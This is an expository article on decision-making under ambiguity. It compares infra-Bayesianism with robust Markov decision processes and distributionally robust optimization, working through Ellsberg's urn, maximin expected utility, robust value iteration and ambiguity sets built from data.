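# Infra-Bayesianism compared with robust reinforcement learning and distributionally robust optimization

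## Deciding with a set of probability distributions instead of one

In the usual theory of decision under uncertainty, the decision maker assigns one probability distribution to the ways the world might be and picks the option with the highest average payoff. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning and distributionally robust optimization, which belong to mainstream machine learning and operations research, instead use a set of distributions and pick the option whose average payoff is highest under the least favourable distribution in the set. Infra-Bayesianism starts from the same rule. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed this theory of learning and decision since 2020 for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

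### Policies, rewards and hypotheses

Reinforcement learning studies an agent that acts, observes what follows, and acts again. The running example in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* is a bird that steps on levers, which sometimes release seeds. A *policy* is a rule that determines the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its next actions, given everything that has happened so far. For example, the bird's policy might be to step on the lever with the best record to date. The *environment* determines the probabilities of the next observation, given the history and the latest action. Together, the policy and environment determine the probability of every possible history. The *expected reward* is the average reward over those histories, weighted by their probabilities. A lever that releases one seed half of the time has an expected reward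 of half a seed each time the bird steps on it.

Much of the mainstream work assumes that the environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Suppose each of two levers releases a seed with probability 1/2 if the bird stepped on it last time, and with certainty otherwise. The state is then the last lever used. When the process has no fixed end, theorists usually discount rewards, counting a reward r at step t as (1 − γ)γᵗr, with γ between 0 and 1. This keeps the total finite and makes early seeds worth more than late ones.

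A policy's *regret* in an environment is the difference between the best policy's expected reward there and its own. With the two levers just described and no discounting, a bird that alternates collects ten seeds in ten steps. A bird that never moves collects an average of 1 + 9 × 1/2 = 5.5 seeds, so its regret is 4.5 seeds.

An agent that knew the environment could work out the best policy at once, but a learner has to begin with a *hypothesis class*, the set of environments it treats as possible, such as all coins with a fixed bias. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability distribution over the class and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is one of the hypotheses. If the coin does have a fixed bias, the assumption holds and the learner's forecasts converge on that bias.

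Two coin sequences from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrate what can happen when none of a learner's hypotheses is true. A learner that starts by treating all biases of the coin as equally likely will, after h heads in n flips, forecast heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation. If the runs instead double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the forecast keeps swinging between 2/3 and roughly 1/3. It is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads, and it leans furthest the wrong way just as a new run begins. More data cannot help, because every hypothesis the learner considers assumes a fixed bias. Real-world learners also lack a true hypothesis, because a learner cannot hold an exact hypothesis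 about a world that contains it and is more complex than it is.

### Ellsberg's urn

One response to lacking a trustworthy distribution is to make decisions without committing to a single one. Economists separate risk, where the probabilities are known, from *Knightian uncertainty* or *ambiguity*, where no single distribution is justified. Knightian uncertainty is named after Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. The name is somewhat misleading because Knight thought that people who face unmeasurable uncertainty still form a probability estimate and act on it, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. Similarly, anyone whose preferences satisfy Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility under one probability distribution, where utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the chooser.

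*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic counterexample. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A bet on the color of one drawn ball pays 100 dollars if it wins. People choose first between betting on red and betting on black, then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". Ellsberg guessed, and experimenters have since confirmed, that people typically take red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Both times they take the bet whose odds they know, which are 30 in 90 for the first and 60 in 90 for the second.

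No probability distribution fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring red to black requires r > b, but preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. Attitudes to money or risk cannot reconcile the choices with a single distribution, because every bet has the same two outcomes. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a change common to both options cannot reverse a preference, because the second pair of bets only adds yellow as a winning colour to both bets in the first pair.

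The pattern is robust but not universal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). In one experiment that Machina and Siniscalchi describe, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the known share of red balls between 20 and 50 percent. The contradictory pair of choices was most common at 33 percent, where the known and unknown odds are most evenly matched. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people suspect whoever offers a bet can manipulate the odds, and a subject with that suspicion could make Ellsberg's choices while reasoning with ordinary probabilities. This explanation matters more for psychology than for someone designing a decision rule, who needs to know whether the choices are defensible and how to compute them.

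### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Instead of picking one distribution, take every distribution that agrees with the description of the urn. Red has probability 1/3, and black can have any probability b from 0 to 2/3:

C = { (1/3, b, 2/3 − b) : 0 ≤ b ≤ 2/3 }

A *credal set*, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means the set contains its limit points, which here guarantees that a worst member exists. "Convex" means it contains every mixture of its members. Including mixtures is reasonable because someone who can rule out neither p nor q has no grounds for ruling out a coin toss between them. It also doesn't change the worst case, because the average of two expectations is never below the lower of the two. The more general term *ambiguity set* covers any set of models or distributions over which one takes the worst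 case.

The *maximin rule* scores each option by its lowest expected utility over the set and chooses the option with the highest score. If option f yields outcome f(s) in state s, and u is the utility function, the score is

V(f) = min over p in C of Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s))

With costs in place of utilities, the same rule picks the option whose highest expected cost is lowest. One can picture the rule as a game in which the decision maker chooses an option first and an adversary, conventionally called "nature", then picks the distribution. If the 100 dollars has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, V is the lowest probability of winning.

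| Bet | Chance of winning | Nature's choice | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | makes no difference | 1/3 |
| Black | b | no black balls (b = 0) | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | no yellow balls (b = 2/3) | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | makes no difference | 2/3 |

Red has a worst-case score of 1/3 against 0 for black, and black-or-yellow has 2/3 against 1/3 for red-or-yellow, which matches Ellsberg's pattern. The contradiction disappears because the worst-case distribution can differ between bets. Oddly, red-or-yellow scores no higher than red alone, although it wins whenever red wins and sometimes when red loses. In this version of the urn problem, the choice comes before any evidence. If evidence arrives partway through, a maximin chooser can come to reject a plan that looked best at the start.

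### What the 1989 axioms prove

So far, the only support for the rule is that it fits an anomaly. Gilboa and Schmeidler's working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in 1989) gave it the kind of foundation that Savage had given expected utility. The options in the paper are "acts", which assign a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. A half-and-half mixture of two acts gives, in every state, a fair coin toss between the lotteries that the two acts assign to that state.

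Under the standard *independence* axiom, if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is constant, meaning that h gives the same lottery in every state, and they call the weaker axiom certainty-independence. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. Their other axioms are conventional. Preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and an act whose outcome is at least as good as another's in every state is at least as good overall.

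The urn example shows why the full independence axiom had to be dropped. A bet on black scores 0, and so does a bet on yellow. If a fair coin decides which of the two to hold, any ball that is not red wins half the time, so the mixture scores 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The mixture scores higher because the two bets hedge each other, but full independence would not allow two equally good bets to combine into a better one. Mixing with a constant act provides no hedge, so the restricted axiom still holds.

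The theorem proves that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u and some credal set C represent them, so that the person weakly prefers f to g exactly when V(f) ≥ V(g). C is unique unless the person is indifferent among all acts. To construct C, the proof finds a distribution for each act under which that act's expected utility equals its score and every other act's expected utility is at least that other act's score. C is the smallest closed convex set that contains all of these distributions.

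Howard Raiffa objected to Ellsberg's choices as early as 1961. He argued that anyone who prefers red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, should also prefer a coin toss between the two preferred bets to a coin toss between the two rejected ones. But both tosses win with probability exactly 1/2, whatever colour is drawn. "Something must give!" Raiffa wrote. Under maximin, the independence axiom fails. The two rejected bets score 0 and 1/3 separately, but a toss between them scores 1/2 because exactly one of them wins on any draw. Raiffa's argument therefore has force only for someone who already accepts independence.

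The theorem derives C from a person's preferences, but it does not show whether C is a sensible set to have. This limit matters more for engineering, because a designer of robust systems works in the other direction, writing down C first and deriving the choices from it. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow for this approach with a second interpretation, in which C contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. The axioms then lead to the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for cases where a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

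### The remote worst case

An obvious objection to maximin is that the worst case can be very far-fetched. With the set C above, a bet on black scores 0 however large the prize, because the urn might contain no black balls. A maximin chooser would therefore take one dollar for certain over a bet that pays a million dollars on black.

The general answer is that the problem comes from the choice of set. Machina and Siniscalchi themselves call C extreme, and note that any set yields Ellsberg's choices if it fixes the probability of red at 1/3 and lets the probability of black range from below 1/3 to above it. Ellsberg proposed a milder rule from the start. His chooser forms a best estimate p₀ and keeps a set D of other distributions that still seem reasonable. The chooser then scores an act by ρ times its expected utility under p₀ plus (1 − ρ) times its worst expected utility over D, where ρ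 measures confidence in the estimate. This is equivalent to applying maximin to a set made by shrinking D towards p₀.

Let p₀ give each colour probability 1/3, let D be the full set C, and let ρ be 0.9. The probability of black then ranges from 0.30 to about 0.367, or between 27 and 33 black balls. A bet on red scores 0.333 and a bet on black 0.300, while red-or-yellow scores 0.633 and black-or-yellow 0.667. These scores still produce Ellsberg's choices, but without the odd tie. The million-dollar bet on black is worth $300,000 to someone who values every dollar equally.

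People seem to be nearer to this than to the extreme set. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 subjects who divided money among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of 1/3 and the other two with unknown probabilities, as in the urn. They fitted a rule that puts a weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best. The best-fitting values of α clustered just above 1/2, the value at which ambiguity has no effect. A fixed uniform distribution better explained the choices of 44.8 percent of the subjects, and the worst-and-best-case rule better explained those of 42.9 percent. Such mild aversion is compatible with maximin. In the urn, a weight of 0.55 on the worst case over all of C gives the same scores as maximin over the range from 27 to 33 black balls.

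With this answer to the complaint, the difficulty becomes choosing the set. An agent whose set is too wide turns down good bets, while a set that is too narrow may leave out the true distribution. In that case the guarantee no longer applies, because V is a lower bound only for distributions in the set.

Two bodies of work address where the sets should come from and what an agent should do with them as it learns. The mainstream work, which includes robust MDPs, distributionally robust optimization and ambiguity-averse reinforcement learning, usually deals with errors in a model. The other is infra-Bayesianism, which the mathematics wiki nLab describes as a theory of reinforcement learning for when realizability fails. Its central idea is that a hypothesis can be a set that only has to contain the truth, so an agent can be right about a world it could never model exactly. Mainstream researchers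 reached the same worst-case rule without this alignment theory. That may support the theory's basic idea, or it may make the theory redundant.

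## Robust Markov decision processes

Unlike Ellsberg's urn, which involves a single choice, a Markov decision process requires the agent to choose at every step. To plan, the agent needs a probability distribution over next states for every combination of state and action. Planners usually estimate these distributions from past data, so the estimates contain statistical errors. Planners commonly compute the best policy as if the estimates were exact, which can seriously degrade performance, as Iyengar (2002) points out in *Robust dynamic programming*.

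A *robust MDP* has a set of distributions for each state and action instead of a single one, and the planner applies the maximin rule to whole policies. Researchers have studied such models since the 1970s, according to Ou and Bi's review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024). The modern form dates from two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Iyengar built his theory on the economics of multiple priors and cites Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose axioms therefore directly influenced robust planning.

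### The robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP consists of states, actions, a reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ under action a, a discount γ between 0 and 1, and an ambiguity set P(s, a) of distributions over next states for each s and a. If π is the agent's policy and P stands for all of nature's choices from these sets, the planner wants the policy that attains

max over π of min over P of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

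Papers on robust MDPs usually leave out the factor 1 − γ, which has no effect on which policy is best.

Comparing policies one by one would take far too long, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Dynamic programming works instead with V(s), the highest expected total that the agent can guarantee from state s onwards. V satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

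The sum runs over the next states s′. The bracket holds the immediate reward plus the discounted value of s′. Nature picks the distribution that minimizes the average of the bracket, and the agent picks the action that maximizes this minimum. The Bellman equation for an ordinary MDP is the same but without the minimum.

The equation requires that nature's choice for one state-action pair not restrict its choices for any other. Iyengar proved that, under this condition, the agent loses nothing by using a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

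### Value iteration for a tiger population

*Robust value iteration* solves the equation by repeatedly updating a guess for V. The initial guess can be anything, such as zero everywhere. In each sweep through the states, the planner finds nature's worst distribution for each action under the current guess, computes the action's value under that distribution, and records the highest value as the state's new guess.

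In one example, a tiger population is either extant or extinct, and each year conservationists choose whether to manage it by protecting it from poachers. With management, the population dies out with probability 0.06 a year. Without management, the probability is between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on how well the groups of tigers are connected, which is hard to estimate. These probabilities come from an infra-Bayesian tutorial, and the costs are added here for illustration. Extinction costs 1 a year forever, managing costs 0.35 a year, and the discount factor is 0.9. The conservationists minimize the total discounted cost and nature maximizes it, so nature sets the uncertain probability to 0.20.

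| Sweep | Extinct | Extant, manage | Extant, do nothing | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 | do nothing |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0.18 | do nothing |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.60 | 0.47 | do nothing |
| 4 | 3.44 | 0.90 | 0.83 | do nothing |
| 5 | 4.10 | 1.24 | 1.21 | do nothing |
| 6 | 4.69 | 1.60 | 1.61 | manage |
| Limit | 10.00 | 5.78 | 5.96 | manage |

The figures in sweep n are worst-case costs for someone who cares only about the next n years. With five years or fewer to go, saving the tigers isn't worth the expense. From the sixth sweep onwards, managing is cheaper. The 5.96 in the last row is the cost of doing nothing for one year and managing from then on.

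The iteration converges because of the discount. If two guesses for V differ by at most 1 in any state, their averages under any one distribution differ by at most γ, because the equation multiplies the guess by γ. Taking the minimum over distributions and then the best action cannot widen the gap. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so there is only one solution and every starting guess leads to it. In the tiger example, the largest error starts at 10 and falls below 0.01 after 66 sweeps. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) shows that ordinary value iteration has the same guaranteed rate, so robustness adds work within each sweep but does not worsen the bound on the number of sweeps.

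With only two states, one can also solve the problem by hand. Extinction costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. If the conservationists always manage, the cost C from the extant state satisfies C = 0.35 + 0.9 × (0.06 × 10 + 0.94C), which gives C ≈ 5.78. If they never manage and the yearly extinction probability is p, the cost is 9p/(0.1 + 0.9p), which is 5.58 at p = 0.14, the midpoint of the range, and 6.43 at p = 0.20. A planner who assumes the midpoint therefore does nothing, while a robust planner, who plans for 0.20, manages. The two policies break even at p ≈ 0.152, so doing nothing is the wrong choice if the midpoint underestimates p even slightly more than 0.012.

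If p is really 0.08, doing nothing costs 4.19 and managing costs 1.59 more. If p is 0.20, doing nothing costs only 0.65 more than managing. A planner who wanted to minimize the largest possible regret would therefore do nothing. Maximin chooses managing because it has the lower total cost at the worst value of p.

Iyengar measured the same trade-off on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the agent decides each period whether to stop and collect a reward or take a penalty and continue. He built the ambiguity sets to contain the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the robust policies earned about 15 percent less reward than ordinary policies if the estimated probabilities were right, but their worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. He suggested that the two kinds of policy differ in only a few critical states. The evidence is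 thin because it comes from three simulation runs, which he called preliminary.

### What the inner minimization costs

In every sweep, the planner must find, for each state and action, the distribution in P(s, a) that minimizes Σ p(s′)v(s′), where v(s′) is the bracketed term in the Bellman equation. In an ordinary MDP, this step is just an average over the n possible next states. How much more computation a robust MDP needs depends on the shape of P(s, a).

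The easiest case is when each next state's probability has a lower and an upper bound. Nature first gives every state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability in order from the worst state to the best, giving each state as much as its upper bound allows. Sorting the n states takes the most time, roughly n log n steps.

More general linear constraints, such as a limit on the combined probability of two states, produce a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the minimization becomes a linear program. Solvers handle a single linear program efficiently, but robust value iteration must solve one for every state and action in every sweep. According to Iyengar, the early polytope models required at least an order of magnitude more computation than ordinary planning. Ou and Bi say that polytopes can also represent statistical uncertainty badly, which makes the resulting policies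 too cautious.

A divergence ball contains every distribution within a given distance t of an estimate q. A common measure of distance is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/q(s′)). When the distance limit binds, the worst distribution in a KL ball multiplies each q(s′) by exp(−v(s′)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, which shifts probability towards bad states. The single number λ controls the size of the shift, so a problem with n unknowns reduces to a problem with one:

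min over p of Σ p(s′)v(s′) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λt − λ log Σ q(s′) exp(−v(s′)/λ) ]

The planner can find λ by repeatedly halving an interval, with one pass over the states per halving. Iyengar also solved the problem exactly in about n log n steps for two other distances: a squared distance that approximates relative entropy, and the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities. In an L1 ball, nature moves probability from the best next states to the worst, up to half the radius in total.

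Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) concluded in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that, with KL balls, robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". Iyengar's timings, which used the squared distance, showed a larger slowdown. On random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, ordinary and robust value iteration both needed about 150 sweeps, but the ordinary version took just under 5 seconds and the robust one just under 9. With 2,000 states, the times were 136 and 650 seconds. His code was not yet optimized, so these times probably overstate how much robustness slows the computation.

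### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation depends on *rectangularity*, which Iyengar took from economists who had proposed it as a condition on beliefs. An ambiguity set is *(s, a)-rectangular* if nature can choose a distribution separately for each state and action, so the full set of models is the product of all the sets P(s, a). It is *s-rectangular* if nature chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions in one state may depend on each other.

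Ellsberg's urn illustrates the difference. It holds 90 balls, 60 of which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone bets on the color of a drawn ball, returns the ball, and bets on a second draw, winning one point for each correct guess. Each draw is a state, and guessing a color is an action.

| Ambiguity set | What nature can vary | Coin toss between black and yellow, one draw | Black on the first draw, yellow on the second |
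|---|---|---|---|
| (s, a)-rectangular | the urn, for each draw and bet | 0 | 0 |
| s-rectangular | the urn, for each draw | 1/3 | 0 |
| Not rectangular | nothing after the first choice | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last two columns show the expected points in the worst case. In the first row, nature can remove the black balls whenever the bet is on black and the yellow balls whenever it is on yellow, so hedging does not help. With one urn per draw, choosing the bet by a coin toss hedges within that draw. With a single urn throughout, betting on black and then on yellow also hedges across draws.

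The example also shows why the Bellman equation needs rectangularity. The equation assumes that nature can make its worst choice at every step, regardless of its choices at other steps. With a single urn it cannot, because removing the black balls to make the first bet lose leaves a good chance of yellow on the second. The equation would give this plan a value of 0, although its true worst case is 2/3.

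Rectangular sets are therefore cautious, sometimes excessively, when one hidden factor drives many transitions. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) reports that s-rectangular sets are less cautious and typically yield better policies when the set comes from data. The Bellman principle still holds for these sets, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but it may have to randomize, as in the coin toss example.

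### A game against nature

An (s, a)-rectangular robust MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum game between the agent and nature. In each round, the agent sees the state and chooses an action. Nature sees both and chooses the next state's distribution from P(s, a). The agent receives the reward, and nature loses the same amount. The robust Bellman equation gives the value of this game. In the s-rectangular version, as Ou and Bi explain, nature must choose before it sees the action, so randomizing can help the agent.

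Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) proved in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* that "perfect duality" holds for finite problems of this kind, even if the sets of distributions are not convex. This means the agent does equally well whether it announces its policy first or nature announces its distributions first.

Nature in this game can pick a different distribution every time the agent returns to the same state, whereas the connectivity of the tiger groups may be fixed and merely unknown. Iyengar showed that this difference doesn't matter as long as the agent's policy depends only on the current state. Against such a policy, nature can do as much harm as possible by choosing one distribution for each state and action and never changing it, so the tiger calculation holds either way. The difference does matter if the agent can learn. Someone who bets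 repeatedly on the same urn can count the colors drawn, and a policy that uses this count can beat every policy that ignores it.

### Hardness without rectangularity

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that planning directly with non-rectangular sets, which could avoid the excess caution, is NP-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no efficient general algorithm is known. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of the result, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may need both randomization and a memory of the whole history.

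*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set contains only two transition kernels, where a kernel is a complete list of transition probabilities. This holds even among policies that look only at the current state and time. Evaluating a given policy is easy with two kernels, because one can compute its cost under each and take the higher one.

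The proof for deterministic policies uses the set partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Li turned each number w into a step with two actions. Under the first kernel, the first action has a loss of w and the second has a loss of zero. Under the second kernel, these losses are swapped. A policy therefore sorts the numbers into two groups, and its worst-case loss is the larger of the two sums. For the numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the lowest worst-case loss is 15, which a policy achieves only by putting 7 and 8 in one group and 4, 5 and 6 in the other. A fast method for always finding the best policy would therefore also solve every set partition problem quickly.

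This construction does not rule out a policy that tosses a coin at every step, since its cost is half the total under either kernel. To cover randomized policies, Li added a second decision to each step, with an extra cost of 1 that the agent can be sure of avoiding under both kernels only if it did not randomize at the first decision. Li also built a small example in which a policy with a worst-case cost of 0 is better than every policy close to it, although the best policy has a cost of −1. Gradient methods improve a policy by small steps, so they can get stuck at the first policy, whereas an ordinary MDP has no such suboptimal local optima.

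According to a summary by Ho and colleagues, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) found in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that (s, a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets are essentially the only ones that allow dynamic programming for every reward function. Researchers have found tractable exceptions, such as models in which a few underlying factors drive all the transitions, but these depend on additional structure. A general-purpose planning method must therefore be somewhat overcautious to remain tractable.

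Rectangular problems are not trivial either. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) studied the problem of deciding exactly whether some policy guarantees at least a given value when the sets are polytopes described by inequalities. For (s, a)-rectangular sets, the problem is in NP because a linear program can check a proposed policy in polynomial time. For s-rectangular sets, they proved only that it is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time method for either case would also solve parity games, a type of two-player game on graphs, and no such method was known for these when the paper appeared.

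These bounds apply when the discount factor is part of the input. If it is fixed, *robust policy iteration* takes polynomial time for (s, a)-rectangular polytopes. It computes the exact worst-case value of a policy, switches to any better actions, and repeats. Suilen and Pérez compared it with a form of value iteration on robust MDPs derived from a small grid game. With 625 states, policy iteration took 15 seconds and value iteration took 333 seconds. With 10,000 states, the times were 392 and 5,298 seconds. With 160,000 states, policy iteration ran out of memory and value iteration exceeded the two-hour limit.

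### Faster updates, continuous states and average rewards

Planning with the less cautious s-rectangular sets used to be slow, because each update had to find the best mixture of actions against nature's joint choice of transition probabilities for all actions. General-purpose solvers could handle only small problems. Ho and colleagues considered sets in which nature has a fixed budget in each state for moving the transition probabilities away from their estimates, and divides it among the actions. They reduced each update to a few simple projection problems, which involve finding the nearest point that meets a condition. Their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than planning in an ordinary MDP, so the computational argument for preferring (s, a)-rectangular sets is now much weaker.

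These methods assume a finite list of states. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a planner has to approximate V with a parameterized function and refit it after each sweep. A robust sweep shrinks the largest error in any state, but the fitting step minimizes an average squared error. Alternating the two steps may not reduce either error, and the estimates can diverge. Earlier convergence guarantees therefore required a very small ambiguity set or a restricted discount factor.

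Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed these restrictions in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* by giving the set a simpler structure. The planner supplies a finite number of kernels, and in each state nature chooses a weighted mixture of them. For a chain of warehouses, the kernels could describe low, normal and peak demand. The method needs only simulated samples from each kernel, and about 1/ε² of them are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, up to the error of the approximating function. Ordinary MDPs already require that many samples, so no method can do much better.

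If we drop the discount and maximize the average reward per step, the argument that value iteration converges no longer applies, because it relied on γ being less than 1. The average can also hide differences between policies. The tigers eventually die out whether or not the conservationists manage them, so the long-run cost is 1 a year under both policies, but the policies avoid different amounts of cost before extinction. Managing avoids 0.65 a year for an average of 16.7 years, or about 10.8 in total, while doing nothing avoids 1 a year for only 5 years in the worst case.

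Theorists call the long-run average the *gain* and the total of such early differences the *bias*. Most earlier work on robust average rewards assumed that the best gain is the same from every starting state. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) allows it to vary. The gain can then depend on whether a very small probability is exactly zero. Suppose a state gives no reward but leads, with probability ε per step, to a permanent reward of 1. Its gain is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is 0.

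Their solution is a pair of Bellman equations for the gain g and the bias h:

g(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) = max over a of min over p of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′)h(s′) ]

The second equation includes only actions and distributions that are optimal in the first, so neither player gives up long-run reward for a temporary advantage. Wang and Atia proved that any finite solution gives the best guaranteed gain from every starting state. Such a solution also yields a policy that depends only on the current state and secures this gain even if nature uses the entire history. A finite solution always exists when the sets are polytopes, but may not exist for curved sets such as KL balls. When one exists, Wang and Atia's planning algorithm converges to the optimal gain, though extremely slowly on some curved sets.

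## Building the set of models from data

The examples of robust planning so far took the ambiguity sets as given, but in practice someone has to construct them from data. Much of the theory of how to do so comes from *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), which mostly studies single decisions, such as how much stock to order. DRO chooses the decision x that minimizes the worst expected loss over an ambiguity set 𝒫 of distributions for an uncertain quantity Z:

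min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ ℓ(x, Z) ]

This is the maximin rule with losses in place of utilities. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand. It also names Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory as one of the approach's foundations. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, DRO reduces to minimizing the average loss. If 𝒫 contains every distribution over the possible values of Z, only the worst value matters.

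Optimizing for a single estimated distribution is risky because the decision that looks best is often one that errors in the estimate make look better than it is. That decision therefore tends to do worse in reality than estimated. Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse.

### Four kinds of ambiguity set

A *moment set* contains every distribution with given averages, such as a mean and variance. Suppose a shop knows only that daily demand averages 20 units. Demand could then reach 100 units on as many as one day in five, with no demand on the other four. If the shop also knows that the standard deviation is 10, Chebyshev's inequality lowers the limit to one day in 64. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set still contains some that years of sales records could rule out.

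*Divergence balls*, such as the KL balls used in robust MDPs, are also common in DRO. The reference distribution at the centre is usually the empirical distribution, which gives each of n observations a weight of 1/n. The designer can shrink the ball as data accumulate. However, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that a KL ball excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome to which the reference gives zero. If the shop has never sold exactly 23 units in a day, every distribution in the ball gives that outcome zero probability.

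A *Wasserstein ball* avoids this problem because it uses a distance that depends on how far probability has to move. If distributions are piles of sand, the distance between two of them is the least work needed to reshape one into the other. Moving a tenth of the probability from 22 units to 23 takes 0.1 units of work, while moving it to 100 takes 7.8. Distributions in the ball can therefore include unobserved values, but the ball limits how much probability they can put on remote ones. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) describes how a Wasserstein ball alone can still lead to excessively costly decisions, and how adding moment constraints can remedy this.

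A fourth kind of set contains *mixtures of known groups*. The shop may know how demand behaves in each of several regions but not how many future customers will come from each. The expected loss is a weighted average of the regional losses. If the weights can be anything, the worst case puts all the weight on the region with the highest loss. Designers can also restrict the weights to a ball around their estimated values.

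*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops tractable approximations for problems that combine several sets, which may be moment sets, divergence balls or Wasserstein balls.

### How a divergence ball reweights the data

To evaluate a decision, DRO has to find the worst distribution in the set. For a KL ball, it can use the same dual formula as robust value iteration, with losses instead of rewards. Let Q be the reference distribution and r the radius of the ball. The derivation starts from a formula by Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues prove in their survey. It expresses relative entropy as a maximum (strictly, a supremum) over functions f:

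D(P‖Q) = max over f of { E_P[f] − log E_Q[exp(f)] }

Any particular f therefore gives a lower bound on D(P‖Q). Choosing f = ℓ/λ for some positive number λ and rearranging gives

E_P[ℓ] ≤ λ D(P‖Q) + λ log E_Q[exp(ℓ/λ)] ≤ λr + λ log E_Q[exp(ℓ/λ)]

The second inequality holds because D(P‖Q) is at most r for every P in the ball. The right-hand side is thus an upper bound on the worst expected loss, whatever the value of λ. The first inequality becomes an equality for the distribution that multiplies Q by exp(ℓ/λ) and rescales the result to sum to 1. The second becomes an equality if λ puts this distribution exactly on the edge of the ball. The best upper bound therefore equals the worst expected loss:

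max over P of E_P[ℓ] = min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log E_Q[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

For example, suppose a predictive model has losses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on four training examples, and the radius is 0.249. The best λ is then 1/log 2, or about 1.44, so each additional unit of loss doubles an example's weight.

| Loss | Weight in the data | Factor exp(ℓ/λ) | Worst-case weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1 | 7% |
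| 1 | 25% | 2 | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 27% |
| 3 | 25% | 8 | 53% |

The average loss is 1.5 under the original weights and 2.27 under the worst-case weights. A second model has a loss of 1.7 on every example, so its average loss is 1.7 under any weights. Ordinary training selects the first model because 1.5 is less than 1.7, while DRO selects the second because 1.7 is less than 2.27. Once the radius reaches log 4, about 1.39, nature can put all the weight on the worst example, so only the highest loss counts.

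The number λ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius, so increasing the radius by 0.01 raises that loss by about 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014.

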